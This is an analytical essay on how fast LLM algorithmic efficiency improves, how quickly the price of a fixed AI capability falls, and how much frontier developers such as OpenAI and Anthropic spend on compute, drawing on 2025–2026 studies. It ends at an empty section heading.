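Three well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at three- or fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that they measure different things, so their agreement doesn't confirm the rate. The estimates are the eight-month halving from Ho and colleagues, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a figure of threefold a year drawn from inference prices.

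Byrnes objects to the estimate by Ho and colleagues because some gains depend on scale. Suppose everyone switched from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs. If the Transformer's advantage was ten times as large at 2025 scale as at 2018 scale, the method would give a tenfold improvement over seven years, or about 40% a year, even though the algorithms had not changed. Byrnes thinks that improvements to the learning algorithm since the Transformer, apart from the Chinchilla correction, add up to less than tenfold, or around 30% a year.

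Amodei's figure of fourfold a year would compound to a 16,000-fold gain over seven years, which Byrnes finds implausible. He suspects that Amodei counts some growth in hardware as algorithmic progress. For example, when a company buys more chips, its utilisation might fall from 60% to 40% because the chips have to exchange more data. Engineers who bring it back to 60% have made a real improvement, which they might call a 1.5-fold gain. But multiplying that gain by the growth in the number of chips counts the same computation twice. Amodei may also have meant only the current rate, which would make the seven-year total irrelevant.

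The price-based estimate is for inference, and Byrnes thinks it is roughly right. He attributes most of the estimated gain to distillation. As the largest models improve, developers can distil from them better small models that can do what used to require a larger model.

As a check on his account, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs about $73, or 600 times less. He suggests this split:

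- cheaper hardware: 6-fold
- better learning algorithms: 5-fold
- better use of the hardware: 2.5-fold
- better data: 8-fold

Only the improvements in algorithms and data reduce the number of operations. Together they account for a 40-fold reduction over seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. The split is a guess that Byrnes did not test. The total is more reliable, and it shows how easily a 600-fold fall in cost can be mistaken for an equal gain in efficiency.

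His objection to the eight-month figure applies mainly when the figure is used to measure invention. A developer that wants to reach a certain error at a certain scale benefits equally from a new idea and from an old idea that works better in a larger run. But the objection makes it risky to apply one yearly rate to every level of capability, because a rate from the largest runs is likely to be too high for small ones.

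### OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI released data on its own progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The data include the pretraining loss of its models, which is their prediction error before any reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to use such figures in shared safety standards.

In METR's analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) examine the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of training. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability its models gave the correct next token had been rising by about 2% a year and is now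 rising by 17%.

The ratio of seven depends on how one fits the trend. METR now gives a range of about four to ten, as the Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The acceleration is less clear in Anthropic's loss curve, which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published on 4 December. The two companies tested their models on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable.

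A faster fall in loss does not have to mean a faster gain in efficiency. Loss depends on effective compute, so doubling efficiency lowers it as much as doubling training computation does. Under a standard scaling law:

**yearly fall in loss ≈ α × (loss − E) × growth rate of effective compute**

Growth here is measured on a logarithmic scale, so a hundredfold increase counts as twice as much as a tenfold one. The term (loss − E) shrinks as models improve, so steady growth in effective compute should make loss fall ever more slowly. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the growth rate of effective compute has to rise at least sevenfold, unless α or E has changed.

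If OpenAI's effective compute had been tripling each year before 2026, it would now have to grow about 2,400-fold a year (3^7.1), which is hard to believe. If it had been growing by only 50% a year, it would now have to grow about 18-fold a year. That could come from five times as much computation and a 3.6-fold gain in efficiency, or from nine times as much computation and a twofold gain, and the loss figures fit both equally well.

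This calculation suggests that the earlier period was unusually slow, and other evidence supports this. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page lists an article explaining that GPT-5 used less training computation than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

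The LessWrong user gw (2026) draws on this history for an alternative explanation in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of research together with a large reserve of unused computing capacity. If so, the steep fall reflects catching up and should slow once the reserve runs out. gw presents this as the default explanation that others need to rule out, not as an established one.

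The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and it's unclear whether the published figures correct for this. The sample of code is small, and Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. The tokenizer change could distort the flat part of the curve but would not explain a break in 2026. A change in training data might explain the break, because a model trained on a larger share of code would predict OpenAI's code better without improving as much at other things.

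Pretraining loss also doesn't measure gains from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that its benchmark index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, midway through the period when OpenAI's loss was almost flat. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers see no matching acceleration in that index in 2026. They suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so benchmark scores can rise while loss stays the same.

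The effect on running costs depends on what lowered the loss. If OpenAI trained larger models, each token now takes more arithmetic. If it found better data or methods, it could match an older model's loss with fewer active parameters, and each token would cost less. Telling these apart would require knowing each model's training computation and active parameters as well as its loss.

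## How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

The price of a fixed capability is what a customer pays for the same work from year to year. It reflects the combined savings from cheaper chips, better serving software, smaller models, shorter answers and thinner profit margins. Estimates of how fast it falls range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

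### Price per token at a fixed score

In March 2025, Epoch AI published price trends for six benchmarks: MMLU, GPQA Diamond, two sets of competition mathematics problems, the programming test HumanEval, and Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. For each benchmark, Epoch AI chose the score of a well-known model such as GPT-4. It then listed the models that reached that score at a lower price per token than any earlier model, and fitted a line through their prices on a logarithmic scale. Prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score.

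The price of matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond fell about 40-fold a year, according to a fitted trend line. GPT-4 scored 33% in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. In December 2024, Microsoft's small model Phi 4 scored 53% and cost $0.12 per million. Between these two models, the price fell 312-fold in 21 months, or 27-fold a year. The trend line gives a faster fall because it starts above GPT-4's actual price, at $53, and ends below Phi 4's, at $0.08.

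The slowest fall was for GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on HumanEval, where the price went from $3.25 to $0.12 per million tokens in 18 months. The fastest was for GPT-4o's score on GPQA Diamond, but that trend rests on four models released within seven months of each other. The price fell about 60-fold in that time, from $7.50 to $0.12, and the 900-fold figure extends the trend to a full year. A 900-fold fall would have brought the price below one cent. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) collected the prices of 318 models in March 2026, and the cheapest still cost one cent per million input tokens.

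Epoch AI warned at the time that the fastest declines were recent and might not last. In February 2026, it added that the study was not ideal evidence because it did not account for reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to developers training for the tests. Price per token also does not reflect how many tokens a model uses, and reasoning models use many more than other models.

### The cost of running a whole benchmark

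Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoid this problem by calculating the cost of running a complete benchmark. They took scores and token counts from Epoch AI's database and multiplied the counts by the lowest prices available from any provider, which they got from archived Artificial Analysis web pages. The latest version of the paper covers April 2024 to November 2025. The largest sample, for GPQA Diamond, has 138 price points from 93 models, because a model appears again when its price changes.

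For each benchmark, they fitted this equation:

**log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time + error**

The price of running the benchmark depends on the model's score and the date. β₁ measures how much more a higher score costs on a given date, and β₂ measures how the price of a fixed score changes from year to year. That price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) each year, so the 5.3-fold yearly fall for GPQA Diamond corresponds to a β₂ of about −1.67. At that rate, a run that costs $10 this year costs $1.88 next year for the same score.

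The logit is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. It stretches the scale near 100%, so going from 90% to 95% counts almost four times as much as going from 50% to 55%. Gundlach and colleagues chose it because scores cannot exceed 100% and earlier research had found that they follow an S-shaped curve as computation grows.

Their main estimates include only models on the Pareto frontier, meaning that no earlier model had both a better score and a lower price.

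| Benchmark | Models included | Yearly fall in price | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | Pareto frontier | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| | Pareto frontier, open models only | 4.6-fold | 2.2 to 9.6 |
| | all models | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| | all open models | 1.2-fold | 0.6 to 2.4 |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | Pareto frontier | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| | Pareto frontier, open models only | 4.7-fold | 1.9 to 11.3 |
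| | all models | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
| | all open models | 2.7-fold | 1.4 to 5.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | Pareto frontier | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |
| | all models | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 |

Gundlach and colleagues summarise the frontier results as a fall of 5- to 10-fold a year.

The estimated rate of decline depends about as much on which models are included as on which benchmark is used. The frontier sample includes a new model only if it improves on earlier ones in price or score, which suits a customer who always switches to the cheapest adequate model. Among all open models, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the interval around that estimate includes a price increase.

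The intervals are probably too narrow, because the equation treats every price point as independent even though one model can supply several. Gundlach and colleagues also dropped price increases, which mostly happened when a cheap host stopped offering an old model. They reasoned that these increases were unrelated to technical progress, but a customer who depended on the old model did pay more.

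SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from public software projects, so it is the closest of the three benchmarks to paid work. It also has the weakest data, with 21 price points from 19 models and only 13 of those points on the frontier. The interval runs from a price rise of almost 50% a year to a 32-fold fall, which Gundlach and colleagues accept is consistent with no progress. They also had no past prices for cached input, so they used current ones. This is a serious gap for this benchmark because repeated input makes up so much of an agent's bill.

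### How much of the fall is algorithmic

Better technology, cheaper chips and thinner margins can all lower a price. To isolate the technology, Gundlach and colleagues use the trend for open models on the frontier. Any company can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. They then remove the effect of cheaper hardware, assuming that hardware costs fall by 30% a year:

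- GPQA Diamond: 4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2-fold a year
- OTIS Mock AIME: 4.7 × 0.7 ≈ 3.3-fold a year

They interpret the remainder, about threefold a year, as progress in algorithmic efficiency, defined broadly to include better training data, distillation and mixture of experts. The two results are similar, but their 90% intervals are wide, at 1.5 to 6.8 and 1.4 to 7.9.

The hardware adjustment by Gundlach and colleagues seems slightly too large. According to its title, the Epoch AI analysis they cite found that performance per dollar improves by around 30% a year, which lowers the cost of a given amount of computation by 23%. Dividing by 1.3, instead of multiplying by 0.7 as they did, raises the GPQA Diamond result from 3.2-fold to 3.5-fold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses the 3.2-fold figure but puts the hardware gain at 1.3-fold, which mixes the two methods.

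Other hardware estimates change the algorithmic part more. It is 3.1-fold if hardware performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, as Epoch AI measured for recent chip purchases. It drops to 1.8-fold using the rough figure of 2.6-fold for chips that run agents, which also counts memory and communication.

The assumption that open models sell near cost is harder to check. Suppose, for illustration, that hosts' average gross margin fell from 60% to 20% during the 19 months of data. That alone would halve prices, a 1.5-fold fall per year, and leave only about twofold per year of the supposed algorithmic gain. Speed also complicates the comparison, because a host can charge less by serving each customer more slowly. A LessWrong commenter raised a similar objection to an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, who agreed that many hosts set prices for fast service but hoped that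 using the cheapest host for each model would limit the problem.

That earlier analysis gives a partial check on the threefold figure. It used mid-2025 prices for both old and new models, so they all ran on hardware from the same period and no hardware adjustment was needed. In a regression on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test, prices for open models fell three- to fourfold a year. When Gundlach and colleagues used the same price data to follow the cheapest open model within each band of scores, the average fall was about 12-fold a year, so the estimate depends on the method. Input prices also fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so tasks with long answers got cheaper more slowly than tasks with long prompts.

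Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap between closed and open models to falling margins. Prices on the full frontier fell only 1.15 times as fast as those of open models on GPQA Diamond, but 2.5 times as fast on the mathematics test. Falling margins do not easily explain this difference, because a customer pays the same price per token for science and mathematics. Closed models may have improved more at mathematics, which would count as technical progress.

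### Faster falls for newer capabilities

The price of a given benchmark score falls much faster for high scores than for low ones. When Gundlach and colleagues grouped models into bands by their GPQA Diamond scores, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. They suggest that distillation or mixture of experts may have helped the more capable models most.

Another explanation is the age of the capability. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, measures the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. It finds that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. A summary of the study, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), reports that the cost of a newly reached score falls at a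 rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later.

Suppose that a result costs $100 when a model first achieves it. If the fall slows evenly between those two rates, the result costs about 29 cents after two years. A steady 13-fold fall each year would leave it at 59 cents. The slower rate matters for longer forecasts, because one that continued at 75-fold would soon be far too low.

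Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The first model to reach a score is also usually a flagship that its developer did not design to be cheap, so the starting price is unusually high. Either effect would help explain the spread between Gundlach and colleagues' bands. GPT-4 had reached 33% on GPQA Diamond more than a year before their data began, so prices for the lowest scores had already gone through their fastest decline, while models reached the highest scores during the period the data cover.

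### Fewer tokens at a higher price

FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, shows how the cost of a result can fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI compares two OpenAI models that both solved about 27% of the problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at high reasoning effort wrote about 43 million tokens. In December, GPT-5.2 at low effort wrote about 5 million, and the cost was roughly three times lower. From these figures:

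- tokens: 43 ÷ 5 = 8.6 times fewer
- price per token: 8.6 ÷ 3 ≈ 2.9 times higher
- saving over a full year: 3^(12/8) ≈ 5.2-fold

A price index based on tokens would have shown almost a threefold increase over those eight months, but the customer's cost for the same score fell at a rate near the low end of the 5- to 10-fold yearly range. The saving came from a model that was more expensive per token but wrote far less. The opposite happened with Alibaba's two Qwen models, where the newer one needed less computation per token but wrote much more. Developers can also train models directly to write less. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially shorter between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

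Roodman and Bye's most striking example depends even more on short answers. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's budget model, reached the same score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall. At Luna's list price of $6 per million output tokens, $0.0004 pays for fewer than 70 tokens, even without counting the cost of the question itself, so Luna must have answered almost immediately, without a long chain of thought. The price in this example also fell much faster than is typical, at nearly 100-fold a year compared with the average of 13-fold.

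Two programming benchmarks also show prices falling faster than that average. WeirdML has 19 unusual machine-learning tasks, for which models write code and revise it after feedback. Between mid-2023 and mid-2025, the cost of reaching a given score halved about every two months, a 65-fold drop per year. Other reasonable fits to the same data give drops of 33-fold to 146-fold. On Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 coding exercises in six programming languages, the cost halved every one to two and a half months. The data cover little more than a year, so the estimates vary widely, from 31-fold to about 3,000-fold a year.

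The WeirdML figures attach mid-2025 prices to each model's release date, which can make prices seem to fall earlier than they did. Matching GPT-4's score cost about $0.60 per task in June 2023. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that Meta released in December 2024, matched it for $0.0014. If that price applied from the release date, the cost fell 57-fold a year. If hosts reached it only in mid-2025, the cost fell 21-fold a year, which is much closer to the 13-fold average, also based on cost per question.

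### Prices in 2026

*What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, published in August 2026 by the neuroscience software company CatalystNeuro, reports that a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index cost about a thirtieth of what it had a year earlier, and that the decline was accelerating. It uses the cost per task that Artificial Analysis measures on the index.

List prices per token show almost none of this decline. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) matched 21,024 list prices to a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores, then estimated how the price of a given capability changed across all the models on sale, including the expensive ones. That price fell by about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. It did not fall from January to July 2026.

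In Zhu's data, capability became cheaper because developers released better models at similar prices. They rarely cut the price of an existing model much, and an index that follows each model's own price fell only 7% a year. The average list price of the models on sale rose slightly. Half of the total decline came in two months, February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and GPT-5 nano entered the data.

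The average price across all models falls more slowly than the lowest price if customers can switch to unusually good-value models. But Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability, and it fell only 1.6-fold a year, or 2.3-fold with a higher cut-off. The 13-fold and 30-fold estimates measure the cost of a whole question or task, so much of the difference probably comes from models using fewer tokens, as on FrontierMath.

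Zhu could not test this explanation properly. The token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to earlier months, and they covered only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier. The resulting index of price per task shows no clear decline, but the data are too limited to contradict the 13-fold estimate.

The estimate also depends on which models customers use. For 56 models with usage data from 2025, Zhu estimates that the price falls sevenfold a year if every model counts equally and 21-fold if heavily used models count more. The usage data come from one marketplace, OpenRouter, where customers can switch models easily, so the weighted figure may not apply to companies with long contracts.

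### Why the estimates differ

| Estimate | Period | What the price covers | Yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI (March 2025) | 2021 to early 2025 | a token from the cheapest model with a given score | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | a benchmark run, frontier models | 5- to 12-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 2023 to 2026 | the cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |
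| CatalystNeuro | year to August 2026 | a task at a given index score | 30-fold |
| Zhu | January 2025 to July 2026 | a token, averaged over all models | 1.7-fold |

Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons why their rate is lower than Epoch AI's first estimates. They count the extra tokens that reasoning models generate, their data start later, and they have almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens cannot explain the whole gap, because Roodman and Bye also count them and still find a 13-fold fall a year. The two studies are compatible on mathematics, where Roodman and Bye report 16- to 19-fold and Gundlach and colleagues' interval extends to 26-fold. For a benchmark score that the best models reached recently, a fall of 5- to 13-fold a year is a reasonable working range.

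Moving the start or end of the data by a month or two can change the result considerably. Zhu's rate drops from 40% to 35% a year if the data start one month later, after the release of DeepSeek-R1. Du finds the sharpest break in token prices in May 2024, when OpenAI launched GPT-4o at half the input price of GPT-4 Turbo and DeepSeek-V2 appeared at $0.14 per million input tokens. Gundlach and colleagues' data begin in April 2024, so they include the price war that followed those launches.

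Du's own trends are much slower than most of those in the table because they do not hold capability fixed. Input prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-priced ones, while flagship prices had almost no trend. The method also limits how far measured prices can fall. Du defines a flagship as a model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price drops to $4 leaves the group instead of lowering its average.

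Prices also depend on profit margins. Over a short period, a substantial part of the fall could come from investors covering AI companies' losses. Du points out that DeepSeek-R1 cost $0.55 per million input tokens when OpenAI's o1 cost $15, and concludes that o1's price reflected market power more than cost. But DeepSeek may also have had lower costs or accepted a lower profit, so the comparison does not show how large OpenAI's margin was.

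However, shrinking margins cannot explain a fast decline that lasts for years. A company that cuts its gross margin from 90% to zero lowers its price tenfold, but it can do so only once. Even if it then sold at half of cost, margins and subsidies together would account for only a 20-fold fall. A price that falls 13-fold a year falls about 2,200-fold in three years.

**Training for the tests.** If developers train small models on problems like those in a benchmark, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Zhu tested for this on ten benchmarks that link older and newer models on the capability scale. Nine had enough data for one of the tests, and six of those showed a pattern consistent with test questions leaking into training data. Removing the six barely changed the ranking of models but altered the spacing between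 them on the scale. A given step up in capability then corresponded to a smaller difference in price, so better models arriving at similar prices added less to the estimated price decline. In the version of the index that takes capability scores at face value, the estimate went from a 2.4-fold yearly fall to a 1.5-fold one. In Zhu's main version, the change was smaller and could be due to chance. The 13-fold estimate may be too high for the same reason, but nobody has repeated it without suspect benchmarks.

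A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a benchmark may still fail at other work. Epoch AI thinks heavily distilled models are more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. It also expects that below some number of parameters, a model cannot be a good general agent however its developer trains it, which would eventually slow the fall in price.

GPT-5.6 Luna costs $1 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, a fifth of the price of GPT-5.5, the flagship OpenAI released eleven weeks earlier. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) compares the two models on 23 benchmarks from OpenAI's launch table. Luna scored higher on 7 of the 10 tests of agentic and professional work, but lower on 14 of the 23 benchmarks overall. On a test of finding information in very long texts, it scored 41.3%, compared with 81.5% for GPT-5.5. A company that uses AI to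 write routine code could have cut its price per token by 80% by switching to Luna, but one that searches long contracts would have had to keep paying for the larger GPT-5.5.

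## What is spent at the frontier

The leading AI companies' bills have grown quickly even as the price of any fixed capability has fallen. Anthropic's yearly rate of spending on computing rose about 90-fold between 2023 and the third quarter of 2026. Discussions of the cost of AI often mix up four kinds of spending:

- the final training run, which sets the parameters of a model that the developer releases
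- the developer's whole research compute, which covers that run as well as experiments and failed attempts
- inference for customers
- evaluation, meaning the tests that the developer or outsiders run on a new model

### Training runs

While the computation used to train frontier models has grown fivefold a year, the cost of training has grown only 3.5-fold, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper chips account for the gap, because their performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year:

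**growth in computation ≈ growth in spending × growth in performance per dollar = 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2**

The match with the measured fivefold growth owes a little to luck, because the figures cover different periods and leave out changes in how well developers use their chips. Developers have also used more chips at once and trained for longer, but neither makes an operation cheaper.

Suppose a final run costs $100 million. If both trends continued for three years, a frontier run would use 125 times as much computation and cost about $4.3 billion. Without cheaper chips, it would cost $12.5 billion.

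### Research compute and total company spending

Developers' research spending covers experiments as well as final training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, media reports indicate that most of OpenAI's computing capacity in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or inference.

Epoch AI has also broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

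| | Anthropic, full year | MiniMax, January to September | Z.ai, January to June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.5 billion | $53 million | $27 million |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Inference compute | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
| Staff and other expenses | $2.9 billion | $134 million | $120 million |
| Research share of compute | 60% | 79% | 95% |

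The Chinese figures come from documents that the companies published when they listed their shares. The Anthropic figures are less certain because they come from press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI derived the inference figure from a reported gross margin of 40%.

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before its stock market listing. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026). Most of this went to research and less than a third to serving customers (Downing, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent more on research compute in those six months than the $4.1 billion reported for all of 2025.

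Anthropic spent $9.863 billion on compute in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, or about $107 million a day. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) compares this with $433 million for all of 2023. At an annual rate, spending rose about 91-fold in a little over three years, or roughly fourfold a year.

OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company spent about $16 billion in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. The electrical capacity of the data centres it rents tripled in both 2024 and 2025, from 0.2 to 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. Its computing power grew faster, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

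The two companies' totals are not fully comparable. Both sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for the compute behind those sales, while OpenAI did not, at least until 2026. Epoch AI estimates that adding the compute Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models might raise OpenAI's total by around 25%.

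Higher spending can also reflect more expensive compute. Sacra calculates that Anthropic's revenue was 2.08 times its compute expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. Revenue rose by 47% between those quarters, from $11.6 billion to $17 billion, so compute expense rose by about 77%. About $5 billion of the third-quarter expense was for compute under short-term contracts, which Anthropic says costs "significantly more" than its long-term capacity. If the premium were 50% (an invented figure), the same capacity under long-term contracts would have cost about $1.7 billion less.

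Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute and infrastructure, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would take more than 22 years to spend that much on compute.

### Running models for customers

The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic has grown faster than either company's compute bill. Together, their annualized revenue rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). It had grown about threefold in 2024 and more than fourfold in 2025.

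The cost of serving those customers seems to have grown much more slowly than revenue, at least at Anthropic. In 2025, inference took about 60% of its revenue. In the first half of 2026, less than a third of its compute bill, or under $3 billion, went to serving customers, which was less than a fifth of its $16.3 billion in revenue. The two shares may not cover exactly the same costs, since the 2025 figure includes everything that Anthropic counts against its gross margin. But the fall is large enough to show that customers' payments are a poor measure of how fast the cost of inference is growing.

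### Testing a new model

Gundlach and colleagues also examined the cost of running a benchmark on each new model, regardless of its score. Although the price of a fixed score was falling 5- to 10-fold a year, the cost of running GPQA Diamond rose. The cost of running SWE-bench Verified was roughly constant, with a fitted trend of 10% growth a year. For some models, running SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

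Gundlach and colleagues attribute this to demand for better models, which are larger and reason for longer. Across all the models they studied, the price of a given GPQA Diamond score fell 3.8-fold a year. The average bill still rose, so the move to higher scores must have raised costs by more than 3.8-fold a year.

Their sample leaves out newer tests with long contexts and agents, which cost much more. An agent with effective caching costs about $0.90 per million tokens at the Claude Opus 5 prices used earlier. If each attempt uses 30 million tokens, the largest budget in the main tests by McFadyen and colleagues, running a 500-task benchmark once costs about $13,000. Anthropic spends that much on compute every ten or eleven seconds, but a university group may not be able to afford to run the benchmark on a dozen models.

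### Coding agents inside OpenAI

Developers also use their own models for research. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 of inference a day through coding agents, and the top tenth of users were each using more than $7,000, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). In total, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less than the humans.

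A tenth of the staff spend $7,000 or more a day and another 40% spend $600 or more, so the average is at least $940 per person a day, or $235,000 over 250 working days.

OpenAI values this use at API prices, the per-token rates outside developers pay, but bears only the cost of the computation. If its gross margin is 50%, as Epoch AI guesses, $600 of use costs it about $300. OpenAI's "researchers" include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

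Daily use by the median researcher rose from close to zero in February to about $50 in April and $150 in June, according to the programmer Willison's (2026) reading of OpenAI's chart. It stayed near that level into July, then rose to around $600 by late August. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the recent growth at a doubling roughly every month. This estimate comes from breakpoint fits, which let the growth rate change at some date, so the latest rate is based on only the most recent data. Doubling every month for a year would mean a 4,096-fold increase, which is hardly possible at this scale.

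Willison guesses that use jumped in late July because staff got access to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, a higher price per token could explain part of the increase, since the chart is in dollars.

Some individuals use far more. Peter Steinberger, who created the open-source agent program OpenClaw and later joined OpenAI, ran up a bill of $1.3 million in a month, or about $43,000 a day, according to The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator's $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost*. Anthropic no longer lets subscribers use OpenClaw on flat-rate plans because it considers that much computation too expensive to provide at a fixed monthly price.

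### Token demand and the capacity to meet it

In May 2026, Epoch AI compared growth in token use with growth in the world's capacity to produce tokens. Google's token count had been growing about tenfold a year, as had the newsletter Exponential View's estimate for all providers. Capacity, assuming a fixed model size and request length, was growing about 3.4-fold a year.

Epoch AI also estimated how many tokens software engineers might use. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or roughly 1 million output tokens per person per day. Apple reportedly lets some engineers spend up to $300 a day, enough for about 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If the 47% of the world's 30 million software engineers who use AI daily used it at these rates, they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

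The date at which demand would exceed capacity follows from the starting levels and the two growth rates:

**years until demand exceeds capacity = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)**

The table applies this to the output given earlier for all the Blackwell racks sold by the end of 2025, running Kimi K2.6.

| Input tokens per request | Capacity, output tokens per second | With demand of 4 billion per second | With demand of 200 million per second |
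|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 1.5 years | 4.3 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 0.4 years | 3.2 years |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | already exceeded | 0.8 years |

The answer ranges from "already" to more than four years, depending mainly on how long the requests are and how much engineers use. The capacity figures leave out about 60% of the world's AI computing power, which is in other chips, and assume that nobody uses the Blackwell racks for training.

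The tenfold growth in demand is uncertain too, because nobody outside the companies knows which models produce the tokens. If the average number of active parameters used per token halved each year, tenfold growth in tokens would need only about fivefold growth in computation. Better models increase the computation needed by making a model of a given size useful for more tasks, but they also reduce it by letting smaller models take over work from larger ones.

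The gap is somewhat smaller for agents, but even the 4.6-fold yearly growth in capacity that Li found is less than half the growth in token use. Over the longer period since 2022, total computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That rate will be hard to sustain, because the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5-fold a year, and the total cannot outgrow sales indefinitely.

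OpenAI and Anthropic can expand their computing capacity faster than the world's for a while by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI estimates that together they had 15–20% of the capacity in operation at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could keep quadrupling only if worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres, already approaching $1 trillion a year, more than doubled annually.

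There were signs of a chip shortage in 2026. The hourly price of renting chips rose by about 30% in the first months of the year, and Anthropic reduced customers' quotas at busy times. The Information has since reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates, so the shortage may have eased.

### When cheaper tokens raise total spending

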